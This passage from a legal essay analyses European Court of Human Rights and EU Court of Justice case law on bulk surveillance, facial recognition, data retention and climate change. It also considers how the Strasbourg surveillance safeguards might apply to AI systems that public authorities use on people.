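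1. The service intercepts communications and initially stores them, along with the data about who contacted whom and when.
2. Computers apply selectors to this material.
3. Analysts examine what the selectors have found.
4. The service keeps and uses the results, and may share them with other bodies or foreign governments.

The interference with privacy grows at each stage. Most communications that a service collects never reach an analyst, and the interference is slight if a computer discards them at once. It is much greater when an official reads a person's emails and sends a report about her to another country.

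The Court therefore required *end-to-end safeguards*. National authorities must assess at every stage whether their measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court, must authorise the operation at the outset, when its purpose and scope are set. The operation must also be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

The judges called these safeguards the cornerstone of any bulk interception system that complies with Article 8. They cited a report by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, which had also singled out authorisation and oversight. The report played only a modest part, since most of the reasoning came from the Court's own earlier cases. The surveillance judgments are therefore better evidence that a general right can support detailed rules than that those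 rules must come from outside sources.

### What was wrong in Britain and Sweden

The British system failed at the authorisation stage. A government minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. Applications for warrants did not describe the categories of selectors that the service would use, and staff could search for a particular individual without prior internal approval. The judges thought well of the commissioner who supervised interception and the tribunal that heard complaints, but their oversight could not make up for these defects. The finding on bulk interception was unanimous (Court press release, *UK surveillance regime*, 2021).

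The Court also found a violation of Article 10, on freedom of expression, because the rules did not properly protect journalists' confidential material. Analysts could deliberately search for a journalist's sources without approval from a judge or another independent body. Voorhoof (2021), in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, pointed out that the UK had already replaced these rules with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 by the time of the judgment.

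Sweden had a much better system. A special court authorised interception in advance, and a Chamber of the Strasbourg Court had found no violation when it first heard the case, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Grand Chamber disagreed by 15 votes to 2, as the Court announced in *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021). It identified three shortcomings in *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021):

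- Swedish law had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that did not contain personal data.
- Nothing required officials to consider an individual's privacy before sending intelligence to a foreign partner.
- The inspectorate that reviewed complaints also had a role in supervising operations, so it could end up reviewing its own work, and it did not give complainants reasoned decisions.

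The Swedish judgment is the better evidence for Bårdsen's view because it shows that a government can lose under Article 8 for lacking a rule on deletion or a step before it shares a file. The applicants had not asked for an end to surveillance. In Centrum för rättvisa's *Sweden's mass surveillance violates right to privacy*, the foundation's head, Fredrik Bergman, called surveillance vital to public safety but wanted "robust safeguards". Critics of both judgments reply that such safeguards legitimise mass surveillance.

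### The eight criteria applied to AI

In both cases the Court assessed the national system as a whole, using eight criteria in place of the six from *Weber and Saravia*. The right-hand column below lists what each of the eight could mean for an AI system that a public authority uses on people.

| What the law on bulk interception must set out | Counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|
| 1. Grounds for authorising interception | A list of the purposes for which the authority may use the system |
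| 2. Circumstances in which the service may intercept a person's communications | Criteria for putting someone on a watch list or giving her a score |
| 3. Procedure for authorisation | Independent approval before deployment, and again after any major change |
| 4. Procedures for selecting, examining and using the material | A log of every search or score, and human review before anyone acts on it |
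| 5. Precautions when sharing the material | Limits on sharing scores and matches; none for sharing the model itself |
| 6. Limits on duration and storage, and rules on erasure | An expiry date for the approval, and deletion of personal data; none for what a model has learned from that data |
| 7. Supervision by an independent authority with power to act on breaches | Outside audit by a body that can suspend the system |
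| 8. Independent review afterwards, with power to act on breaches | A complaints body that can examine one result and have it corrected |

Much of this already appears in AI standards. The Council of Europe recommends in its handbook that AI systems that may affect human rights keep complete, tamper-proof audit logs, which oversight authorities can consult. The Court's staff have collected similar material for its judges in a background paper, *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It summarises a 2020 resolution on AI in policing and criminal justice, in which the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for a register of all AI applications in the public sector, human rights impact assessments before and during use, independent oversight and judicial review.

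On the third criterion, the surveillance judgments require more than the AI treaty. The Framework Convention requires testing before first use only "as appropriate", and does not require independent approval of a system. A judge who wanted to require independent approval would find better authority in *Big Brother Watch*.

The fifth and sixth criteria have only partial counterparts, because a trained model is different from a file. If one police force gives its model to another, the second force can score new people without receiving any personal records. Deleting a person's record from the training data does not undo its effect on a model already trained on it. The Framework Convention has no specific rule on either problem, so judges would have to devise one or find it elsewhere.

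None of the eight criteria requires a system to be accurate. Unlike an intercepted call, which records what someone said, a risk score is a prediction. It can be wrong about a person, or less accurate for one ethnic group than another, even when officials have followed every procedure. Judges will find little guidance on this problem in the surveillance cases, so AI standards on reliability and testing would add the most here.

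### Glukhin: facial recognition and a cardboard figure

The Court came closest to judging an AI system in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). *Facial recognition technology, democracy and human rights* (Palmiotto and Menéndez González, 2023) describes the case as the first judgment on whether facial recognition technology is compatible with human rights.

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Russian law lets people demonstrate alone without notifying the authorities, unless they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". The anti-extremism police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, identified him within two days and arrested him at an underground station on 30 August. A court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object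 and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

Glukhin believed the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through live cameras on the underground. He had very little proof. The police report attributed the identification to unspecified "operational-search activities", and his only evidence about the cameras was his own account that the arresting officers had mentioned them.

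The Court accepted his account, for several reasons:

- Nothing in the pictures revealed who he was, and no one had offered another explanation for the speed with which the police identified him.
- The government did not deny using the technology, and it left the Court's direct question about it unanswered.
- In its defence the government cited a decree on cameras that detect and identify "target persons", which the judges read as an implicit admission that the police had used live facial recognition.
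- Reports described many other cases in which Russian police had identified protesters this way.

The judges also took into account that Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition or tell the person concerned. If a state keeps no logs, the Court may draw conclusions from the surrounding facts. *Glukhin* therefore gives applicants a second way to overcome state secrecy. Under *Zakharov* an applicant may not need to prove that the state used a power against him, while in *Glukhin* the Court required proof but made it easier to supply. However, the judges limited this to "the particular circumstances of the case", and an applicant would find it harder to win against a government that denied the allegation and gave a plausible account of ordinary detective work.

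The Court had "strong doubts" about the quality of the law. The law allowed the police to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which seemed to cover any court proceedings. It did not limit whom they could target or for what purpose, and the government had pointed to no rules on authorisation, supervision or remedies.

The judges nevertheless decided the case on necessity. They considered facial recognition particularly intrusive and held that its live use requires the highest level of justification. The data revealed Glukhin's political opinions, his offence was minor, and nobody claimed that he had endangered anyone. Using such technology against peaceful protesters could also discourage others from protesting. The judges found no pressing social need for it and held that Russia had violated Article 8 as well as Glukhin's freedom of expression under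 Article 10.

The Court awarded him €9,800 in compensation, plus costs. Russia had stopped corresponding with the Court in March 2022 and left the Convention that September. The judges declined to say whether facial recognition could be justified in general. National courts are still deciding that question. 39 Essex Chambers (2026) traces the British cases from *Bridges* (2020) to *Thompson and Carlo* (2026).

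### What the judges took from the specialised instruments

The *Glukhin* judgment reproduces parts of five specialised instruments: a UN report on technology and protest, the 1987 recommendation on police data, the Law Enforcement Directive, guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, and the 2021 *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* adopted by the committee responsible for Convention 108.

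Only the 2021 guidelines reappear in the Court's analysis of Article 8, where the judges cite them once in finding that facial recognition is particularly intrusive, especially when it is live. The reference contributed to the ruling, because the Court went on to require a high level of justification, which Russia could not provide.

The same guidelines also contain technical standards, which call for national law to set a minimum reliability and accuracy for the algorithm, make audits possible and ensure that the process is traceable. The Court quoted that passage but did not apply it. It had no need to, because the police had found the right man. *Glukhin* therefore leaves open whether judges would apply an accuracy standard in a case about a false match. The Court also did not adopt the UN report's recommendation that states never use facial recognition to identify people at peaceful assemblies.

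### The record by December 2026

Bårdsen observed in December 2025 that none of the Court's key judgments on technology concerned AI "as such". The handbook likewise stated a month later that the Court "has yet to directly address AI", and classed *Glukhin* as a case about technology with AI features.

No judgment or pending application at the European Court of Human Rights is known to have cited the Framework Convention or the AI Act by December 2026. The judges are almost certainly aware of both. The Court put the Framework Convention first in its staff's survey of AI standards, but stressed that the survey did not anticipate any decision.

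The Court has nevertheless begun to consider algorithms in its reasoning. In a judgment of 19 May 2026 on insults in a TikTok video, it considered the platform's "rapid algorithmic amplification" when assessing the harm, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 3/26* (2026). The dispute was about what the user had said, and the judges did not have to decide whether the algorithm met any standard.

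The AI Act has got further at the Luxembourg Court. A Bulgarian court has asked it about Article 86(1), which entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that the case involves automatically generated invoices. EU Law Radar describes another reference, C-245/25, in which the referring court asks whether an expert's check of an automated result satisfies that right, and whether a national court may seek a ruling on provisions that do not yet apply. The Luxembourg Court's answers could also help someone like the teacher, who has to show in Strasbourg what an adequate explanation consists of.

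The Strasbourg court may first rule on AI in an advisory opinion rather than in response to an individual complaint. Bårdsen also mentioned Protocol 16 to the European Convention, which allows the highest courts of participating states to ask the Grand Chamber for an advisory opinion on a case before them. The opinion does not bind the court that asked for it, but the Grand Chamber could give one while the national case was still under way.

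## The view that safeguards legitimise mass surveillance

Supporters of using new standards to interpret older rights count *Big Brother Watch* as a success, but critics count it as a defeat. The Court agreed with the applicants that the British rules were defective, but on the bigger question it held that a state may intercept the communications of people it does not suspect of anything, provided there are safeguards. If judges treated AI the same way, a state might be able to keep almost any AI system as long as someone independent audited it.

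### Five questions, of which the Court asks one

The critics object to *procedural review*, in which a court judges a surveillance power by its authorisation, supervision and remedies instead of asking whether the power should exist. *Kanev* is a new example, because the Court found Bulgaria's safeguards inadequate and did not consider that question.

Martin Scheinin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, and the legal scholar Sophie Duroy responded on the blog Strasbourg Observers in September 2026. They agreed that Bulgaria had violated the Convention, but they called the judgment "a puzzling read" and asked in their title how far the Court can sail "tied to the mast of proceduralist review".

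They had made the full argument in June. Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, list five questions that a court should ask about any interference with privacy:

1. Does it leave the essence of the right, its inviolable core, untouched?
2. Is it in accordance with the law?
3. Does it serve a legitimate aim?
4. Is it necessary, and the least intrusive way to achieve that aim?
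5. Does the benefit outweigh the harm?

Duroy and Scheinin argue that the Strasbourg Court now examines only the law in mass surveillance cases and leaves the rest to governments. In 2021 the Court said that its eight criteria covered necessity as well as legality. But when Duroy and Scheinin searched both of that year's Grand Chamber judgments for the word "proportionality", they found that, wherever it appeared in the Court's own assessment, it described something national authorities ought to consider. They argue that national security, which Article 8 lists as a possible justification, has become an exception to the right. The Court's approach also gives governments a reason to legalise their most intrusive programmes, since a statute with the right sections is most of what they need to satisfy the Court.

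A court that asked whether bulk interception works would have found little evidence that it does. In 2015 SURVEILLE, an EU-funded project that Scheinin coordinated, gave mass surveillance at best a medium score for usefulness. That year David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, published six short accounts of investigations in which bulk data had helped. According to Duroy and Scheinin, analysts in at least four of them were following up an existing suspicion, so the cases do not show that bulk data can reveal an unknown plotter.

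Another reason for doubt is that a system that sounds very accurate can still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a country of ten million people has 100 terrorists, and a system flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 terrorists and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of those it flags will be a terrorist.

Bulk interception may still be useful, because analysts can combine a weak signal with other information. Anderson reviewed it again in 2016, with access to classified material, and concluded that there was a proven operational case for it. The Strasbourg judges did not have that access and could not have checked his conclusion.

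### Judge Pinto de Albuquerque's opinion

Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, one of the 17 European Court of Human Rights judges in *Big Brother Watch*, agreed that Britain's bulk interception had violated Articles 8 and 10, but rejected the core of the majority's reasoning in a long separate opinion. He wrote that Britain's position amounted to "trust us". He complained that the government had not disclosed how many selectors it used, how many cables it tapped or how it chose them, and that the Court had decided the case without insisting on these details.

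He also disputed that bulk interception was inevitable. By his count, 23 European states explicitly or implicitly prohibited non-targeted bulk interception and only seven operated it. On those figures, the Court could have narrowed Britain's margin of appreciation, as it had in *S. and Marper*. He accused the majority of ignoring the consensus. The strength of this argument depends on the count, because a state that has never legislated on bulk interception has not necessarily rejected it.

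His other main objection concerned the eight criteria. The majority described the safeguards as fundamental but then assessed each national system as a whole, so strength in one area could make up for weakness in another. He concluded that no single safeguard was mandatory, and expected "zealous secret services" to take advantage of this.

Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that the majority had accepted that if bulk interception "is useful it should be permissible". He would have allowed a service to search an internet cable for the communications of an identified or identifiable person whom it reasonably suspected of a serious offence or of activities harmful to national security. He would have prohibited searches for unknown suspects. A judge would have had to approve each selector and supervise the operation throughout, and the service would have had to tell the person afterwards unless this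 endangered national security.

Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak accepted more of the majority's approach but raised an objection that is harder to answer. Whoever authorises surveillance in advance has to check the request against criteria, and if the criteria are vague, the check is worth little, however independent the person doing it. They noted that British law let ministers authorise interception in the interests of national security, a term it apparently did not define anywhere. The same problem arises with AI. If the law requires an audit of the teacher's risk score but sets no limit on how many people the software may wrongly label as violent, the auditor can report the error rate but has no basis for rejecting the system.

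Academics made similar criticisms. Monika Zalnieriute accused the Court of "procedural fetishism" in *Procedural Fetishism and Mass Surveillance under the ECHR* (Verfassungsblog, 2021). Watt argued in *Much Ado About Mass Surveillance* (2021) that the judgment condoned mass surveillance as a useful tool against terrorism and serious crime, though she acknowledged that the safeguards were new.

Pinto de Albuquerque ended by writing that the Strasbourg court lagged behind the Luxembourg court, which he called "the lighthouse for privacy rights in Europe". *Human rights and the future of surveillance* (2018) recounts that two judges had already observed a "developing chasm" between the courts when a Chamber first decided the case. The courts differed most on data retention.

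### Luxembourg forbids general data retention

*Data retention* is a legal duty on telecoms and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications so that the state can access them later. The records show who contacted whom, when, and from where, but not what they said. After the bombings in Madrid and London, a 2006 EU directive required every member state to make companies keep these records for between six months and two years.

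Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the Irish rules, and more than 11,000 people joined a challenge in Austria. Courts in both countries asked the Luxembourg Court whether the directive was valid. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the judges struck it down. They accepted that it left the essence of privacy intact, because companies did not keep the content of communications, and that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But they found that the records, taken together, could reveal a person's daily habits, movements and social circle, and that the directive covered practically the entire European population.

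The judges applied a test of *strict necessity*. A law may interfere with personal data only as far as its aim strictly requires, and it must use objective criteria to connect the data to that aim. The directive had no such criteria. It covered people with no link to crime, did not limit which offences could justify access, and did not require a court or independent body to approve requests. It also let states choose a retention period without regard to how useful each kind of data was.

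Governments could still argue that the directive had failed because it combined these faults, and that general retention with better safeguards would be lawful. The Luxembourg Court heard this argument in cases from two countries. In Sweden, the operator Tele2 told its regulator the day after *Digital Rights Ireland* that it would stop retaining data, and the regulator ordered it to resume. In Britain, the MP Tom Watson and others challenged a 2014 law that allowed the home secretary to make companies keep records for up to twelve months.

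In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) the Court rejected the governments' reading and held that EU law did not permit the "general and indiscriminate" retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime and even with strict rules on access. States could require targeted retention if objective evidence linked the people or places covered to serious crime. The police would normally need prior approval from a court or independent body to use the data, and would have to inform the people affected once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

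Critics of procedural review have this alternative in mind. The Luxembourg judges told Sweden to stop collecting the data of people who had no connection with serious crime, rather than telling it to appoint a better inspectorate.

Duroy and Scheinin report that Norway intervened in *Big Brother Watch* to urge the Strasbourg Court not to import the Luxembourg court's concepts, because of the strict necessity test.

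### The exceptions of 2020 and 2024

France and Belgium still required companies to keep everyone's records for a year, arguing that they needed the records for national security as well as for fighting crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Luxembourg Court upheld the ban on such retention for fighting crime but allowed an exception for national security. A state facing a serious national security threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data. The order must have a time limit, though the state can renew it, and a court or independent body must be able to review it and give a binding decision.

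The judges also set different rules for different kinds of data, depending on how much the data reveals. They allowed states to require general retention of the IP addresses from which people connect, but only to protect national security, combat serious crime and prevent serious threats to public security. States could require companies to keep customers' names and contact details for the investigation of any crime. In the same ruling, the Court also considered the automated analysis of communications data, which is closer to AI.

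The Luxembourg Court upheld the ban on general data retention for fighting crime in 2022, when it rejected a German law with retention periods of only four and ten weeks. The rules on IP addresses changed in April 2024. A French agency pursued people who shared films and music illegally. Organisations representing copyright holders collected file-sharers' IP addresses, and the agency obtained the names from internet providers and sent warnings. Illegal file-sharing is hardly a serious crime, so the scheme looked doubtful under the 2020 ruling.

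The full Luxembourg Court approved such schemes on conditions. It reasoned that keeping IP addresses is not necessarily a serious interference if providers store them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life. States can then require general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime. After earlier warnings, the agency needs approval from a court or independent body before it again links the same person to the title of a shared work.

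The position since then is as follows:

| What companies keep | For national security | For serious crime | For any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | Allowed during a serious threat, for a limited time and subject to review | Banned | Banned |
| Traffic and location data for targeted people or places | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Everyone's IP addresses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if stored in strict separation |
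| Everyone's names and contact details | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The ban may loosen further. In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on police access to data, in which it promised to assess the case for new EU data retention rules.

An essay on Verfassungsblog read the Luxembourg cases up to 2020 as judicial pushback against the normalisation of surveillance. Duroy and Scheinin think the pushback ended with the 2020 ruling, when Luxembourg started to converge with Strasbourg, and they partly blame Strasbourg's influence. The dates do not fit that explanation very well, because the Luxembourg Court created its national security exception seven months before the Grand Chamber decided *Big Brother Watch*. Pressure from governments is a likelier cause. Duroy and Scheinin themselves cite critics who thought the Luxembourg Court surrendered in its 2024 ruling to states that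 had refused to comply with the earlier ones.

Even so, more of the ban survives than the word "convergence" suggests. EU law still bars a state from obtaining everyone's location data to investigate burglaries, or even murders, whatever safeguards the state offers.

### What Strasbourg borrowed

The Strasbourg Court at first treated data retention as another form of secret surveillance. According to Dimitrova (2022), Bulgaria had amended its retention law after *Digital Rights Ireland*. The Court found the amended law inadequate in *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), but Dimitrova explains that it applied the same kind of safeguards test it used for secret surveillance. It did not ask whether Bulgaria could make companies keep everyone's data at all.

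The Court came closer to that question in *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (February 2024). Škoberne, a former judge, had been convicted of taking bribes, based partly on telephone records that Slovenian law required companies to keep for 14 months. The Court found that the retention itself violated Article 8, because a general and indiscriminate duty to keep data could not limit the interference to what was "necessary in a democratic society". The authorities' access to his records and their use of them were therefore also unlawful. The Court's reasoning and vocabulary are close to those of the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

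But the Strasbourg Court did not adopt the Luxembourg court's system of permitted and prohibited purposes, and it partly faulted the quality of the law. A government could still argue that a more carefully drafted law on general data retention would comply with the Convention.

The borrowing is easier to trace in *Podchasov v. Russia*, decided in the same week. Russian law required messaging services to keep the content of all communications for six months and data about them for a year, give the security services access, and supply whatever was needed to decrypt messages. The authorities ordered Telegram to help them read the encrypted messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone, and Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained to the Strasbourg court.

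The Strasbourg Court held that a law giving the authorities access to the content of communications "on a generalised basis and without sufficient safeguards" impairs the very essence of the right to private life. Duroy and Scheinin point out that the Luxembourg Court used the same formula, without the words about safeguards, in *Schrems* (2015), a case about transfers of personal data to the United States. Under the Luxembourg formula, general access to content is unlawful by its nature, whereas the Strasbourg wording allows a state to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

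Duroy and Scheinin nevertheless welcome *Podchasov* as the first clear recognition that privacy has a core no government may touch, even for national security. They find it hard to reconcile with the British and Swedish judgments of 2021, and suspect the Court of trusting Western European governments more than others. Their suspicion has some basis, as the Court called bulk interception "valuable" without public evidence of what it had achieved. But Russia's law also differed in substance, since the security services had direct access to stored messages and the demand for decryption affected every user's security. *Škoberne*, which Duroy and Scheinin mention only in passing, fits the suspicion poorly because Slovenia is an EU member state that few people would class with Russia.

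### In defence of procedure

Defenders of procedural review argue that it is what an international court can realistically achieve. Governments accept an order to appoint an independent supervisor more readily than an order to give up a capability their security services consider vital, and the supervisor remains after the case ends.

What happened after the 2020 ruling supports the point about acceptance. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, relied on the national security exception to preserve general retention, but required the government to reassess the threat periodically. French companies therefore went on keeping everyone's records, and the prohibition, with its broad exception, became in practice a procedural requirement.

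Procedural rulings can lead states to create oversight bodies. Bulgaria set up the National Bureau to supervise covert surveillance after a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights, according to the news agency Novinite. Police Human Rights Resources' *Ekimdzhiev and others v. Bulgaria* reproduces a passage from a later ruling, in 2022, in which the Court described the country's surveillance laws as "significantly improved" but still short of the minimum.

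However, the Bureau did not prevent abuse. Euronews (2022) reported that a parliamentary commission had found eavesdropping on more than 900 Bulgarians, including politicians, journalists and activists, between the start of the protests in 2020 and May 2021. Prosecutors denied any illegal eavesdropping on politicians. The Bureau had existed for years by then, and it barely investigated Kanev's complaint. Bulgaria lost another case in February 2026, when the Court held unanimously in *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* that national law let the secret services place undercover agents in organisations and the liberal professions without effective guarantees against abuse (Vassileva, 2026).

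The defence is therefore right that procedural judgments produce institutions, but those institutions may be weak. Prohibitions need institutions too, because someone has to check whether the police have stopped collecting prohibited data. The Luxembourg Court attached independent review to its national security exception for this reason. The disagreement is over whether the supervisor should only check that the authorities followed their own rules, as under a purely procedural approach, or should also be able to tell them that they may not hold certain data, as under the Luxembourg Court's approach.

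### Audit it or forbid it

A French law of May 2023 on the Paris Olympics is a likely test case for AI. It allowed software to analyse footage from public cameras and pick out suspicious events at large gatherings. The law ruled out facial recognition and the use of biometric data, but Duroy and Scheinin argue that the software does use biometric data, because it cannot single out a person's behaviour in a crowd without processing physical characteristics. Toulouse had used similar software since 2016 without a legal basis.

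If the Strasbourg Court applied its eight criteria, France would have a reasonable chance of winning, because it has a statute and a stated purpose and could add any logs, audits and complaints procedures the judges found missing. France would not have to show that the software had ever detected an attack.

The EU Court of Justice's rulings on data retention suggest a different starting point, though they concern communications records and would apply to cameras only by analogy. Software that analyses everyone who walks past is general and indiscriminate. A court following those rulings would forbid its permanent use against ordinary crime, but might allow it for a limited time during a serious threat, or in places where objective evidence justified it. That would probably cover an Olympic stadium, but not an entire city centre all year round.

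Duroy and Scheinin go further, arguing that the software threatens the essence of privacy, which would make it unlawful whatever the benefit. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of that essence, which covers intimate subjects, such as health and desires, and confidential relationships, such as those with a spouse or doctor. A camera in a station does not obviously intrude on either, although one outside an abortion clinic might.

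Legislators can also draw such lines. The AI Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in cases such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding suspects in listed serious crimes. The European Parliament had wanted a complete ban, and France led the push for exceptions. Duroy and Scheinin report that Hungary authorised facial recognition for all types of minor offence in March 2025. A year later, the Swedish government proposed a law on police use of live facial recognition.

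The Act also forbids systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, which could help the teacher. If the Strasbourg Court read that rule into Article 8, she would not have to prove that her score was inaccurate. The judges would need to know only what the software was for and what kind of information it used, not how it calculated the score. The police would presumably answer that the score merely supports an officer's own assessment of objective facts linked to a crime, which the Act allows. The Court would then have to decide whether the officer had made any real assessment of his own.

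The most detailed audit requirement in the retention cases comes from the 2024 anti-piracy ruling, in which the Luxembourg Court relaxed its ban. An independent body must regularly check the security of the French anti-piracy agency's data processing system and how reliably it detects possible offences. Where the agency needs prior approval to link someone to a shared work, the review cannot be entirely automated. The Strasbourg Court has never required a reliability test for software that identifies protesters.

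## The view that judges should not import standards states have not accepted

Some critics of the Strasbourg Court, including some of its own judges, want it to import fewer outside standards. They argue that governments and parliaments choose which treaties to accept, and that a court makes that choice for them when it imports a treaty they declined. Critics can hold this view without opposing AI standards themselves. Other critics, including Duroy, Scheinin and Judge Pinto de Albuquerque, want the Court to demand more of governments.

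### The argument from consent

A treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it, usually after its parliament had seen the exact text. Governments stay out of some treaties, join others with reservations, and accept the European Social Charter article by article. If judges read a treaty that a state has declined into Article 8, the state takes on much the same duty without agreeing to it. Turkey made this argument in *Demir and Baykara* and lost, but the argument has come up again in disputes over intelligence and climate change.

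An international court's rulings are also hard to undo. A parliament that dislikes how a national court reads a statute can amend it, but overruling the Strasbourg Court on the meaning of Article 8 would require every member state to ratify a protocol amending the Convention. A government that cannot get such a protocol ratified must comply, hope that the judges change their minds, or withdraw from the Convention. Thym (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, considers withdrawal a real risk, particularly by the United Kingdom after its next general election.

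Borrowing may also affect the standards governments write. Officials often agree to a recommendation because it is not binding. If they expect judges to rely on it later, they have a reason to oppose or weaken it. That would be a serious problem for AI, where much of the technical detail is in guidelines.

The usual answer is that states agreed to the Court's method as well as to the Convention's text. Article 32 gives the Court jurisdiction over all questions about what the Convention means. Half of today's 46 member states joined the Council of Europe after 1989, more than a decade on from *Tyrer*, so they could see how the judges interpreted the Convention. But a state can accept that the meaning of a right will develop and still object that a particular ruling has gone too far.

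### The dissent in Kanev

Two judges of the European Court of Human Rights, Darian Pavli and Úna Ní Raifeartaigh, dissented in *Kanev*. They found the case inadmissible, mainly on a narrow ground. Kanev had asked the Agency whether it had used intelligence methods against him, not whether it held data about him, and the dissenters could not fault the Bulgarian courts for taking the request literally. The majority assumed that any surveillance would have left a record. The dissenters replied that officers can watch a group of people at a protest without opening a file on any of them.

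They also objected to bringing data protection law into the case, writing that data protection and the oversight of intelligence agencies have "rather different origins and purposes". Intelligence work tends to fall outside both national and supranational data protection law, and data protection authorities have little or no oversight of it. Where the rules cover an intelligence service, they tend to protect the personal data of its own staff.

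States have built their safeguards against abusive surveillance piecemeal, to suit their own history and institutions. The Court has given them wide latitude, as long as they meet its minimum standards. Those standards rely on clear legislation, independent supervision and other checks on the system as a whole. They do not give everyone a right to know whether they have been under surveillance, whereas data protection law normally starts from a person's right to ask about their own data.

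Judges Pavli and Ní Raifeartaigh considered the existing surveillance cases adequate. They wrote that the *Kanev* judgment "unnecessarily reinvents the Court's methodological wheel" and that mixing surveillance law with data protection law would cause confusion. An intelligence service might indeed be unsure how many other data protection rules the Court will now apply.

The argument from consent is weaker in Bulgaria's case. Convention 108+, on which the majority drew, was not in force, but Bulgaria had ratified it and agreed to apply it provisionally, so it could hardly complain that the judges had relied on a text it never accepted. A state that has not ratified Convention 108+ would have a better complaint, because the rule in *Kanev* is an interpretation of Article 8, which binds all 46 member states of the Council of Europe.

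No state ratified the surveillance criteria that the dissenters preferred either, since judges had developed those themselves. The dissent is more convincing as an argument about whether the rules suit the body they are applied to. Rules designed for hospitals and phone companies may suit an intelligence service badly, regardless of who has signed them. The AI Act, much of which follows the model of EU product safety law, could also be a poor fit if a court applied it to police work.

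### Climate agreements and Article 8

The Court's judges had already disagreed about borrowing standards in a case about climate change. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is an association of more than 2,000 women in Switzerland, with an average age of 73, who campaign for stronger climate policy. In 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss authorities to cut emissions enough to help keep global warming well below 2°C. One of the four had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day. The authorities refused, and the women lost in the national courts.

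In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 gives people a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change. The Grand Chamber found, by 16 votes to 1, that Switzerland had violated Article 8 (European Court of Human Rights, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures*, 2024).

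The judges used climate instruments to decide what effective protection requires. Jean-Monnet-Saar's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* reproduces the passage requiring states to adopt measures to prevent a dangerous rise in temperature, "in line with the international commitments undertaken by the member States". The judges named the UN's climate convention, the 2015 Paris Agreement and the findings of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science.

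The Court gave states little discretion over the aim of combating climate change but wide discretion over the means. Switzerland still lost because it had not quantified how much the country could emit, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed its own reduction target for 2020.

The judges also looked to outside texts when deciding who could sue. None of the four women met the Court's strict test for complaining about climate policy in her own name, but the judges allowed the association to bring the case. They supported this decision by citing the Aarhus Convention, which gives environmental groups access to the courts. Nearly all member states had ratified the convention, although it does not cover climate litigation.

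*Soft law* means standards with no binding force, such as recommendations, guidelines and political pledges. The climate instruments are only partly binding. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but each party sets its own emissions target, and the IPCC's reports are scientific assessments. Critics of the judgment argue that the Court turned voluntary commitments into a duty that individuals can enforce.

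### Judge Eicke and the Swiss response

Tim Eicke, the British judge, cast the only vote against the finding on Article 8. He agreed with his colleagues that Switzerland had denied access to a court, but wrote that they had created a new right with no basis in the Convention's text or the Court's case law.

Eicke relied heavily on what states had refused to accept. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly called for a protocol on the right to a healthy environment, but governments had never adopted one. Eight governments had intervened in the Swiss case, and he took submissions in the climate cases as further evidence that the omission was deliberate. He cited the 1986 ruling on divorce, which also concerned a deliberate omission.

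Eicke also found the Paris Agreement's approach hard to reconcile with the work of a court that enforces one minimum standard for all. The Kyoto Protocol had set binding emissions cuts for some countries. In Paris, governments deliberately moved to a system in which every country takes part but chooses its own contribution according to its circumstances.

He also doubted that the Court could assess the evidence. A UN review of earlier Swiss climate submissions had required 21 experts in six specialist areas, and the next Swiss report was 297 pages long. He noted that Swiss voters had rejected a revised climate law in a June 2021 referendum, and warned the Court against appearing to treat that vote as part of the violation.

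His point about the missing protocol is good but not conclusive. A government may vote against a new right because it opposes the idea, or because it thinks existing rights already cover the problem.

Many Swiss politicians agreed with Eicke. In declarations adopted in June 2024, both chambers of parliament accused the Court of judicial activism and called on the government to tell the Council of Europe that Switzerland did not need to do anything more. In August the government reaffirmed its commitment to the Convention, but argued that Switzerland already met the judgment's requirements on climate policy and criticised the decision to let associations sue. The Committee of Ministers kept the case open and in March 2025 asked for more information on how Switzerland had quantified its emissions limits.

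### Filling in a duty or creating one

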